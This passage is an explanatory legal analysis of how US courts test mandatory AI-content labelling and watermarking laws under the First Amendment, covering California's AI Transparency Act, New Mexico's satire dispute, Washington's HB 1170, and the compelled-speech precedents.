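# Legal limits on mandatory labels for AI-generated content

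## What AI labelling laws require and how US courts test them

AI labelling laws require someone to mark images, audio, video or text that artificial intelligence has made or altered. Some require a visible label, meaning a notice that people can see or hear. Others require a hidden mark, meaning a machine-readable signal or record in the file that people do not perceive. Several US states and the European Union have adopted such laws, often out of concern about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person or event. In the United States, these laws raise a First Amendment issue. The amendment protects freedom of speech against federal and state governments, and courts interpret that freedom to include a right not to speak. A law that requires a label may therefore compel speech, meaning that it makes a person or company say something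 when they might have chosen to say nothing or something else. Whether a court upholds such a law depends heavily on which of several tests it applies.

In August 2026 the Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site, sued the members of New Mexico's ethics commission over one such label. The Bee had posted a mock travel advertisement featuring an AI-generated version of David K. Thomson, a state Supreme Court justice who was on the November ballot. A 2024 state law requires a prominent disclaimer on covered political advertisements that use AI to generate or manipulate images, video or audio, according to The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026). The speaker here is the Bee, not the company whose software was used to generate the justice's likeness, and the state supplies the sentence that the Bee must add.

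Supporters of the law describe it as a safeguard against deepfakes and election misinformation. The Bee argues that a notice at the start of a joke ruins it, an argument that The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* (2026) also reports. The Bee's chief executive, Seth Dillon, accused the state of "stuffing words into our mouths". The Bee objects to having to say that AI made the video, even though the statement would be accurate.

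### How the laws differ

Labelling mandates vary in who must comply, what content they cover, whether the label must be visible or hidden, and what penalties apply to violations.

California's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, puts its main duties on providers, the companies that make AI systems available. It applies to services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary. Providers must embed a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, and must offer a visible label that users can choose to include. A later amendment extends the act to platforms, which host or distribute content made by others. From 1 January 2027, according to the legislative digest in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*,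 large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data, which records where a file came from and how it was changed.

Other laws put the duty on the person who publishes. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a Montana law that requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. Laws on synthetic performers, computer-made figures that stand in for human actors, put a similar duty on commercial advertisers. Users and advertisers can be hard to tell apart. The Bee uses AI tools, and New Mexico's law covers it because its satire may count as political advertising.

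Legislatures face a trade-off in choosing which content must be labelled. A blanket labelling rule, which requires a label on all AI-generated content whatever its subject, purpose or risk of deceiving, covers a great deal of material that deceives no one. A rule limited to election content fits the harm more closely, but it singles out a subject on which the First Amendment gives speakers the most protection.

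California's penalty is $5,000 per violation. According to the National Law Review, each day of noncompliance is a separate violation, so a thirty-day breach could cost $150,000. Only public officials can sue to collect the penalty. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the required disclosures. Large platforms will face the same daily penalty once their duties begin, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

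| Who must act | Current example | Content covered | Visible or hidden | Penalty or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | California AI Transparency Act | AI-generated images, video and audio | Hidden mark compulsory; visible label at the user's choice | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| User who publishes | New Mexico House Bill 182 | Covered political advertisements with AI-made or manipulated images, video or audio | Visible | State ethics commission enforces it |
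| Advertiser | Montana's law on AI in political advertising | Negative political advertisements with AI-generated content | Visible | Federal judge has barred enforcement against the parties who sued |
| Platform | California Assembly Bill 853, from January 2027 | Content on large online platforms | Platform must detect provenance data already in the file | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

### Why an order to speak is treated like an order to be silent

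The modern rule against compelled speech comes from a 1943 Supreme Court case about schoolchildren. West Virginia required pupils to salute the flag. Children who refused faced expulsion, and their parents risked a $50 fine and 30 days in jail, according to Middle Tennessee State University. The Court struck down the requirement and overruled its own decision from three years earlier. In the opinion's best-known sentence, reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court wrote that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other questions of opinion. It also suggested that a government needs a stronger reason to compel speech than to silence it.

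*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the rule from reciting words to displaying them. New Hampshire put the motto "Live Free or Die" on passenger licence plates and made it a crime to cover it. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness who rejected the motto on religious and political grounds, taped over it, refused to pay the fines and spent 15 days in jail. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects "the right to refrain from speaking at all", and that the state could not make a private car a "mobile billboard" for its message. The state argued that the motto helped police identify passenger cars, but the pattern of letters and numbers on the plates already did that. The state also wanted to promote state pride, but the Court held that this interest could not outweigh Maynard's right not to display the message. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a driver no more affirms the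 motto on a licence plate than an atheist who uses coins affirms "In God We Trust".

Both of those cases concerned creeds and slogans, whereas an AI label states a fact. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) held that compelled statements of fact burden fully protected speech just as compelled opinions do. A study had found that North Carolina's largest professional fundraisers were keeping well over half of what they raised for charity. The state then ordered professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what average percentage of their receipts had gone to charities over the previous twelve months. The Court struck the requirement down. Writing for the majority, Justice Brennan gave the example of a law requiring anyone who spoke in favour of a government project to begin with the average cost overruns of similar projects. Such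 a law would burden the speaker even if the information were true and useful to the audience.

The majority also thought North Carolina had easier ways to inform donors. It could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, or prosecute fundraisers who lied.

In a footnote, however, the *Riley* majority accepted that a state may require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. Justice Scalia refused to join that footnote because he thought a state could punish deliberate deception but could not impose a precautionary notice on speakers who had misled no one. A short AI label looks more like the notice of professional status than like the percentage figure, because it discloses how the message was made without evaluating it. But the footnote was not necessary to the decision, and the resemblance depends on how the label affects the message around it. The Court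 worried that a donor who disliked the percentage would hang up before the fundraiser could explain it. The Bee makes a similar argument about a viewer who learns how the joke works before hearing it.

Volokh (2018), in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, finds two separate ideas in these cases. Some compulsions also restrict speech, because they stop a speaker from presenting exactly the work he or she wants. Volokh calls such a work a "coherent speech product", and his examples include newspapers, parades and the fundraising pitches in *Riley*. Other compulsions restrict nothing but intrude on the autonomy of the person who must speak. He concludes that forcing facts into a coherent work is generally unconstitutional, but a duty to reveal facts separately may often be lawful. On that view, New Mexico's notice, which appears inside the Bee's own video, is harder to defend than a duty to publish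 the same information elsewhere.

### The three tests

None of this makes every compulsory label unlawful. It means that the government must justify the label, and the tests differ in how good the justification has to be. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, boil the choice of test down to two questions. Does the law regulate commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale or has a close tie to one? If so, does the disclosure qualify for the more lenient of the two commercial tests? (Election disclosure rules have a test of their own, exacting scrutiny.)

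**Strict scrutiny** is the default test for laws that dictate the content of speech, and laws rarely survive it. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for lawmakers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes narrow tailoring as requiring the least restrictive way of reaching the goal. A challenger who can point to a workable alternative that burdens less speech will therefore usually win.

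**Intermediate scrutiny** comes from a dispute over electricity advertising. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The commission extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, in order to save energy. One of the utilities challenged it, and in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) the Supreme Court set out a four-step analysis:

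1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it and the government may ban it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest.
4. The rule must be no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The Court found that saving energy was plainly a substantial interest. It also saw a direct link between advertising and demand, since the utility would be unlikely to fight the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales. The commission's other aim, fair electricity rates, failed at the third step because its connection with advertising was too speculative. The ban failed at the fourth step because it covered every promotional advertisement, including those for heat pumps and other equipment that might not increase energy use, and the commission had not shown that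 a narrower rule would be ineffective. The Court suggested that the commission could instead require advertisements to include information about the relative efficiency and expense of the service. Compulsory disclosure thus first appeared in this test as the milder alternative to a ban, which partly explains the Court's relaxed attitude to disclosure five years later.

**Zauderer review** is named after Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. In the spring of 1982 he advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers, offering to represent women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. He would charge a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers. The advertisement said that clients who recovered nothing would owe him no legal fees, but it didn't mention that they might still have to pay the costs of the lawsuit. Many clients don't realize that lawyers treat costs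 and fees as separate charges. Zauderer received well over 200 inquiries and filed lawsuits for 106 women. The Supreme Court of Ohio publicly reprimanded him, partly for failing to mention the costs.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the US Supreme Court rejected the parts of the reprimand that punished him for offering legal advice and for including a drawing of the device, because both were accurate. It upheld the part about costs. Commercial speech earns its protection mainly by informing consumers, the Court reasoned, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in keeping a particular fact out of an advertisement. A compelled commercial disclosure passes this test if:

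- it consists of purely factual and uncontroversial information, in that case about the terms of the lawyer's services;
- it is reasonably related to a government interest, in that case preventing the deception of consumers; and
- it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The test is lenient largely because a state does not have to choose the least restrictive rule or address every part of the problem. Ohio also did not need a survey to prove that readers would confuse fees with costs, since the Court found the danger self-evident. Justice Brennan, in a partial dissent, thought the majority had exaggerated the difference between forcing speech and suppressing it. He would have required disclosure rules, too, to directly advance a substantial interest, which would have brought the test close to *Central Hudson*.

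Courts still disagree about how far this leniency extends. Some judges would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, as in Zauderer, but Sokhansanj and Arnold describe that as a minority position. Courts have applied the test to warnings about cigarettes and cell phone radiation, and to country-of-origin labels on meat. Branum would also apply it to a rule requiring subscription chatbots to tell users that their responses are AI-generated and may contain errors.

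### One label under each test

Suppose that a state requires the words "AI-generated" on every advertisement that contains an AI-made image, and that a hotel chain sues.

Under Zauderer review the state would probably win. If the court accepts that the label is purely factual and uncontroversial, the state needs to show only that it is reasonably connected to the aim of keeping customers from mistaking an invented room for a photograph of a real one. That danger is about as obvious as the confusion between legal fees and costs in Zauderer, so the state might not need a survey to prove it. A two-word label is also a small burden on the hotel. It would not help the hotel to argue that the state could have relied on its ordinary law against false advertising.

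The same rule is doubtful under intermediate scrutiny. An AI-made picture of a sea view that the hotel does not have is misleading, so it fails at the first step and the state may forbid it outright. The dispute would be over images that do not mislead, such as an accurate rendering of a room or a cartoon sun in the corner of the page. Protecting customers is a substantial interest, but the state would have to show that the label directly advances it, probably with some evidence that customers notice and understand the words. The rule also has the same weakness as New York's ban on electricity advertising, because it covers much speech that does not threaten the state's interest. A rule limited to realistic images of the thing on sale would be much more likely to survive.

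The requirement would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. A court would not normally apply that test to hotel advertising, but it might well do so if the state extended the requirement to satire or documentary films. The state would then need a compelling interest and have to explain why no less restrictive measure would work. *Riley* already supplies the obvious alternative of prosecuting people who actually deceive others.

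### What a preliminary injunction decides

Challengers often ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, the harm the challenger would suffer in the meantime, the hardship to the other side and the public interest. The judge's prediction about who will win can change as evidence comes in, and it is least certain when the legal test depends on facts, such as whether a label works.

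California also requires a related kind of disclosure from AI developers, who must publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block that law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, but chose intermediate scrutiny over Zauderer review because the case was so far from misleading advertising. Bernal thought it was too early to tell whether the summaries went further than necessary, and added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later on. The law stayed in effect while xAI appealed, and its constitutionality remained undecided.

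The Montana ruling went the other way but was also limited. According to MediaPost, the judge found the state's law "likely" unconstitutional, which is not a final judgment. O'Neil (2026) reports in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* that the order protects one former state lawmaker and his political action committee. Other advertisers in Montana could make the same argument and would have reason to expect success, but the order does not cover them. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general, not only as applied to the person suing.

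## Whether a watermark is speech, and whose speech it is

An objection to a watermark, which is one kind of hidden mark, needs more steps than the Babylon Bee's objection to a disclaimer. Nobody sees the mark, and several parties have a hand in it. A user makes the file that contains it, one company supplies the software, and another company may distribute the result. The compelled-speech argument against such a mark has four premises:

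1. The content is protected expression.
2. The mark adds a message to it.
3. The law forces that message on someone who has a right not to deliver it.
4. No lenient test applies.

If all four premises are true, the government must satisfy strict scrutiny and will probably lose. But a premise can be true for a user and false for a provider or a platform, so a state may be able to impose a duty on the company that makes an illustrator's software even if it cannot impose that duty on the illustrator.

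### Whether AI output is protected expression

Users have the strongest First Amendment claim. Someone who makes a cartoon or a protest video with an image generator is still expressing an idea. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, an article from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues that First Amendment doctrine "does not reset itself after each technological advance". It cites a case brought by a satirist who uses AI to parody politicians, in which a federal court applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law on election deepfakes.

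Courts have not settled whether a provider can claim the same protection for what its system produces. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the service and fallen in love with a chatbot version of a character from *Game of Thrones*.

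The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. She rejected that defence for the time being, writing that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. (An LLM, or large language model, is the system that generates a chatbot's text.) The companies had to explain how a chatbot resembles other media that courts protect, not just point out that those media are protected. Middle Tennessee State University reports that Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but that she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it.

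Conway drew on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and let the tool decide which posts are hateful. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes her asking whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" had then made an expressive choice. The same doubt applies to an image generator. Its developers make many choices when they train it, but they don't decide what a particular picture will show.

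Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that the judge asked the wrong question, because words strung together are speech by definition. He thinks a court could reasonably question who the speaker is. He also suggests that the defendants relied on their users' right to listen, rather than their own right to publish, because a company that avoids calling itself the publisher keeps its defences against other claims, such as defamation.

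Free-speech advocates were just as critical. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) faults the order for overlooking "the full array of rights-holders", since a chatbot's answer may involve the rights of more than one party. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output should be protected because the alternative is to let the government decide what AI systems may produce. A more cautious essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, concludes that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not all. The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, which left Conway's order as one trial judge's provisional view.

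Newer cases have kept the question open. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she argues the First Amendment does not protect the company. If a provider claims its system's output as its own speech to defeat a labelling law, a plaintiff may use that claim against it in a defamation suit like Starbuck's.

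Whether the output is speech matters less for labelling than it does in these damages suits. Courts have reviewed country-of-origin labels on meat as compelled speech, even though meat expresses nothing, so a provider could object to a compulsory mark even if Conway was right about chatbots. The output's status mainly affects which test a court applies. If an AI-made picture is only a product, the mark looks like any other product label, and Zauderer review becomes more likely. If the picture is expression, *Riley* becomes relevant, and a judge must consider how the mark affects the work.

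### What California's law now requires

California's AI Transparency Act has changed twice since the legislature passed it in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the act's start and added duties for platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI models for download. On 30 September 2026, Senate Bill 1000 rewrote the provider rules with immediate effect.

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), removes the threshold of one million monthly visitors or users. The act now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Providers also no longer have to offer users a visible label. The bill's findings suggest this is because people lose trust when the visible and hidden information about a file conflict.

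The hidden mark remains compulsory in images, video and audio, as far as it is technically feasible. The duty does not extend to text. The mark must contain the following, or link to a permanent website that does:

- the provider's name;
- the name and version of the AI system;
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content;
- a unique identifier; and
- whether the system created or altered the content.

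Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the colour do not trigger the duty. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, a demanding standard given how unreliable watermarks can be.

Each provider must also offer a free verification tool. A person uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool shows whether that provider's system made or altered the content, along with any provenance data it detects about the system. The tool may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. A provider can send people to another company's tool if that tool can read the provider's marks. A tool has to recognise only one provider's output, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several.

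SB 1000 also replaces the 96-hour rule for revoking licences. A provider that knows a licensee has disabled the marks now has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the provider must tell the state attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees.

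| Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any publicly accessible generative AI system | Hidden mark in images, video and audio; free verification tool | 2 August 2026; for systems below the old user threshold, 30 September 2026 |
| Licensee | Repair a non-compliant system or stop using it within 96 hours of a notice | 30 September 2026 |
| Platform with more than two million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show users what is available, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
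| Site that hosts AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required marks | 1 January 2027 |
| Maker of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Hidden mark switched on by default, with a choice for the user | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that date |

The ordinary $5,000 penalty is unchanged, and a public official who wins also recovers legal fees. Violations are counted daily for providers, large platforms and device makers, but not for licensees or model-hosting sites. Systems that primarily serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. A provider that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, also counted daily.

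Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, notes that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for services that provide only their own video games, television, films or interactive experiences. The exemption now covers only video games, so a streaming service that offers the public its own AI system can no longer rely on it. The change brings the act closer to regulating artistic work, where First Amendment protection is strongest.

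As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the act. The closest case is xAI's challenge to California's law on training data, now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

### Whether a hidden mark conveys a message

California could defend the hidden mark as a product specification. Carmakers stamp an identification number on every chassis, and few people would call that number the carmaker's speech. On this view, a rule requiring image generators to write a record into their files regulates how a product works, and the record conveys no message to a person looking at the picture.

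Challengers reply that data can be speech too. FIRE lists "even just metadata", meaning data that describes a file, among the things a government generally cannot compel. Three older cases about computer code give this position some support.

Two court cases on whether code is speech concerned federal export controls on encryption software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that a mathematician's encryption source code was expression, because programmers use code to communicate ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code that a law professor wanted to post on his website.

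*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was less favourable to the programmers. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech. But it reasoned that a computer can execute code without anyone reading it, and that the law was aimed at what the program did. It therefore asked only whether the rule served a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that kept the program off the magazine's website.

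A watermark that a detector can register only as present or absent is almost purely functional, and *Corley* would help a state defend it. California's mark is harder to describe as functional because it records several facts, which the verification tool turns into readable text. In its findings, the legislature also said the purpose was to let consumers check where content came from. The state would struggle to defend the mark as useful information for consumers while also arguing that it conveys no information.

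A court is therefore likely to treat California's mark as a compelled disclosure. The mark's invisibility still matters because it reduces the burden on everyone involved. In Volokh's terms, a hidden mark leaves the coherent speech product as its maker presented it, so the Bee's joke would work just as well with one in the file.

The cases about code bear more directly on California's duty for model-hosting sites. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that does not mark its output. Because that rule prevents people from distributing code, it looks more like the encryption controls than a label. With the user threshold gone, it can also affect systems that hobbyists and university researchers release for free. The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a post on a personal blog, argues that coverage treating the bill as a deepfake-labelling measure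 misses what matters to people who work on open models.

California would cite *Corley* in response and argue that it is regulating what the software does. It could add that many of these downloads consist of model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Programmers exchange ideas by reading source code, but hardly anyone reads weights for that purpose. No court appears to have decided whether the difference matters.

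### Whose message the mark is

The mark names the provider and describes the provider's system, so the provider is the most obvious speaker. This makes it easier for the provider to complain of compelled speech, but it also helps the state argue for a lenient test, because a company that discloses facts about its own product is in a position similar to Philip Zauderer's. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues in xAI's appeal that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that produce accurate information about commercial products.

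Providers can point to decisions less favorable to disclosure requirements, including Judge Bernal's choice of intermediate scrutiny in the xAI case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit went further and found a California law likely unconstitutional because it made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Those reports required companies to take positions on contested categories such as hate speech and disinformation, whereas including a time stamp and a version number does not.

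A hobbyist who gives away an image model has a better argument against a mandatory watermark than OpenAI or Google does, because a free release by an individual may not be commercial speech. Dropping the user threshold closes a gap that someone who wanted unmarked images could have used. That helps the law in court, because courts ask whether a law leaves such gaps. But it also extends the law to people who may not fall under the lenient test.

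Users would have a weak argument that California has made their pictures carry a message, as New Hampshire did with George Maynard's car. The motto on Maynard's licence plate was visible to other drivers and stated an ideal that he rejected. A hidden mark records how a system produced the picture, and it reaches only people who check the file or see its data on a platform. The act puts no duty on ordinary users and sets no penalty for a user who removes the mark. The mark also does not have to name the user, which limits any conflict with the right to speak anonymously that the Supreme Court recognised in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The unique identifier could still threaten that anonymity if a provider can match it to an account.

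### Blanket rules for users

A blanket labelling rule that applies directly to users is much harder to defend. FIRE objects that such rules don't target any specific problem and would burden nearly all AI-generated media, most of which deceives no one. It accepts that a state may require factual disclosures in speech that proposes a sale, but argues that this exception cannot justify a rule for every picture a person makes. By FIRE's reasoning, the state cannot order an illustrator to disclose that she used an image generator, just as it cannot order her to disclose which brushes she used.

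FIRE also argues that the labels could make deception worse. It says a label would suggest that an honest artist's work was somehow deceptive, while people who intend to deceive would use tools from other states or countries, or fake their pictures without AI. Audiences might then trust an unlabelled fake more, because they expect AI content to carry a label. These are predictions about how people behave, which a state could try to rebut with evidence.

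The best reply to the comparison with brushes is that people often treat a photograph or recording, unlike a painting, as proof that something happened. A realistic AI-made video of a politician taking a bribe implies that a camera was there. A label corrects that implication, much as Ohio's rule about legal costs corrected what clients would otherwise have assumed. The *Riley* footnote on professional status also gives the reply some support.

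This reply works for realistic content that could mislead someone, but it does not justify requiring a label on a watercolour of a dragon, which no viewer would mistake for a photograph. A state that wants to rely on it has to limit the law to realistic, potentially misleading content, which a blanket rule does not do. A blanket rule applied to users' non-commercial work would probably face strict scrutiny, and it would probably fail because a narrower rule is easy to describe.

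In its article, FIRE lists Washington's House Bill 1170 among the bills that require disclosure whenever speakers use AI, and it testified against the bill. The legislature passed a revised version in March 2026, by 46 votes to 3 in the Senate and 55 to 38 in the House, and Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March. It takes effect on 1 February 2027. Ferguson had asked for the bill to combat AI-generated misinformation, according to *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026).

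The final law puts no labelling duty on artists or other users. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) applies to providers whose systems have more than one million monthly users and are available to consumers for personal use. They must include provenance data in AI-made or materially altered images, video and audio, to the extent that this is commercially and technically reasonable. The data must be difficult to remove, and using a common technical standard for watermarks or metadata meets that requirement. The law does not require a visible label or information about any identifiable person. It also drops the requirement, in the version that FIRE criticised, that providers offer a detection tool.

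Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as a matter of consumer protection. That framing should help Washington argue that it is regulating a commercial product. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), included findings that provenance data would help the public judge whether content is authentic and reduce the risk of misinformation, but the enacted text omits them. The state can still explain its purpose in court, but the findings would have made it easier to answer FIRE's complaint that the bill serves no particular interest.

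### Platforms after *Moody v. NetChoice*

A platform's claim to be a speaker rests on how it selects and arranges what other people post, since it has usually neither made the content nor supplied the AI system. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms' ability to remove or demote posts and required them to explain individual decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws.

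The Supreme Court's majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which articles to print. A state may not override those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The majority did not decide whether a platform also engages in expression when its feed responds only to what users do online.

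Lower courts are still working out how far this protection goes. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) describes a February ruling that built on *Moody* and stopped Virginia from limiting minors' time on social media. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that Meta relied on the same precedent when it sued over California's restrictions on personalised feeds for teenagers. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block those restrictions while the case continues. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a very critical account, reads the order as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

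California's provenance duty interferes with editorial choice much less than the laws in *Moody* did. A platform may still remove AI-generated posts, promote them or ignore them. It must detect provenance data already in a file and give users a clear way to see it, including the name of the AI system or camera if the data contains one. It can show the details in its own interface, link to them or let users download the file with the data attached. The duty not to strip the data comes closest to controlling what a platform publishes, because it limits how the platform may process a file it has chosen to host. But this duty covers only knowing removal, and only where keeping the data is technically feasible.

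Platforms would argue that the feed is their own expressive work and that the state is inserting material into it. They have used that argument successfully against warnings. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The judge applied strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). NetChoice is now challenging California's mental health warnings for social media, objecting that the state is forcing services to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

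Provenance data differs from these warnings in ways that should matter: the state does not write the text, and the text does not criticise the platform or its service. What a user sees depends on the file, and a file without provenance data produces no statement about AI. *Moody* suggests a fairly mild test for disclosure duties. The majority cited *Zauderer* when discussing the requirement that platforms explain their individual decisions, and told the lower courts to consider whether that requirement unduly burdened expression. A small link beside a picture would probably pass that test, although a platform might show that checking billions of files is a heavy burden.

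*Moody* also made facial challenges, which attack a whole law at once, harder to win. The Supreme Court sent both of NetChoice's facial challenges back because the lower courts had concentrated on the best-known feeds. A court must first work out everything a law covers, including services such as direct messaging, and then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the lawful ones.

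In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the whole of California's law on the design of online services for children, because NetChoice had not carried its burden under this requirement. But in an earlier appeal in the same dispute, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against one provision, a duty to write reports on the risks that a service posed to children. *NetChoice v. AG California* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that ruling. The duty raised the same First Amendment problem for every business it covered, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to sort the lawful applications from the unlawful ones.

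A facial challenge to California's platform rules would face the difficulty that defeated NetChoice in March. The rules cover social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging and search engines, and a service that only stores files makes few editorial choices. The rule for providers may be easier to attack as a whole because every provider must embed the same kinds of facts. If a court invalidates one provision of AB 853, the severability clause directs it to keep any others that can operate without that provision.

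## When an AI disclosure counts as commercial speech

A court hearing a challenge to an AI disclosure law has to decide early whether the law compels commercial speech, because the more lenient tests normally apply only if it does.

Whether a court classifies a disclosure as commercial speech often settles the case. In four disclosure cases decided between August 2024 and November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for every requirement it classified as commercial speech and against every one it classified as non-commercial. A requirement classified as commercial speech can still fail. In 2019, the same court blocked San Francisco from requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks.

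### What makes speech commercial

The Supreme Court's narrow definition of commercial speech covers speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as a hotel's advertisement of a room for $90 a night. Much of what companies publish is harder to classify because it mixes selling with information or opinion.

*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) dealt with such a mixture. A manufacturer of contraceptives wanted to mail pamphlets to people who had not asked for them, which a federal law restricted. The pamphlets promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning, so the manufacturer claimed full First Amendment protection. The Court classified them as commercial speech because of three features, which lawyers now call the Bolger factors:

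- The manufacturer conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements.
- The pamphlets referred to particular products.
- The manufacturer had an economic motive for mailing them.

A message can be commercial without having all three features. A company also cannot gain full protection for an advertisement just by linking its product to a public debate.

The factors fit compulsory disclosures poorly, because a company makes such disclosures to comply with the law, not to win customers. The Ninth Circuit therefore treats the factors as a starting point. It has also applied the commercial-speech tests to messages that inform people about an actual or potential transaction, such as the radiation warnings that cell phone retailers must give and the information that San Francisco landlords must give tenants, before negotiating a buyout, about how to contact tenants' organisations. Judges Koh and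 Bea disagreed about how far this wider definition reaches in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a dispute over drug prices.

Whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech also depends on the speech around it. In *Riley*, North Carolina argued that its rule covered only commercial speech because the percentage figure concerned the fundraiser's profit. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that such a statement is commercial on its own. But the fundraiser had to make it during a charitable appeal, which has full protection, and the Court held that the two were too intertwined to separate. An AI label inside a satirical video could lose its commercial character in the same way.

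### Four disclosure cases in the Ninth Circuit

None of these cases involved an AI label, but together they are the best guide to how the Ninth Circuit would classify one.

| Case | What the law compelled | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
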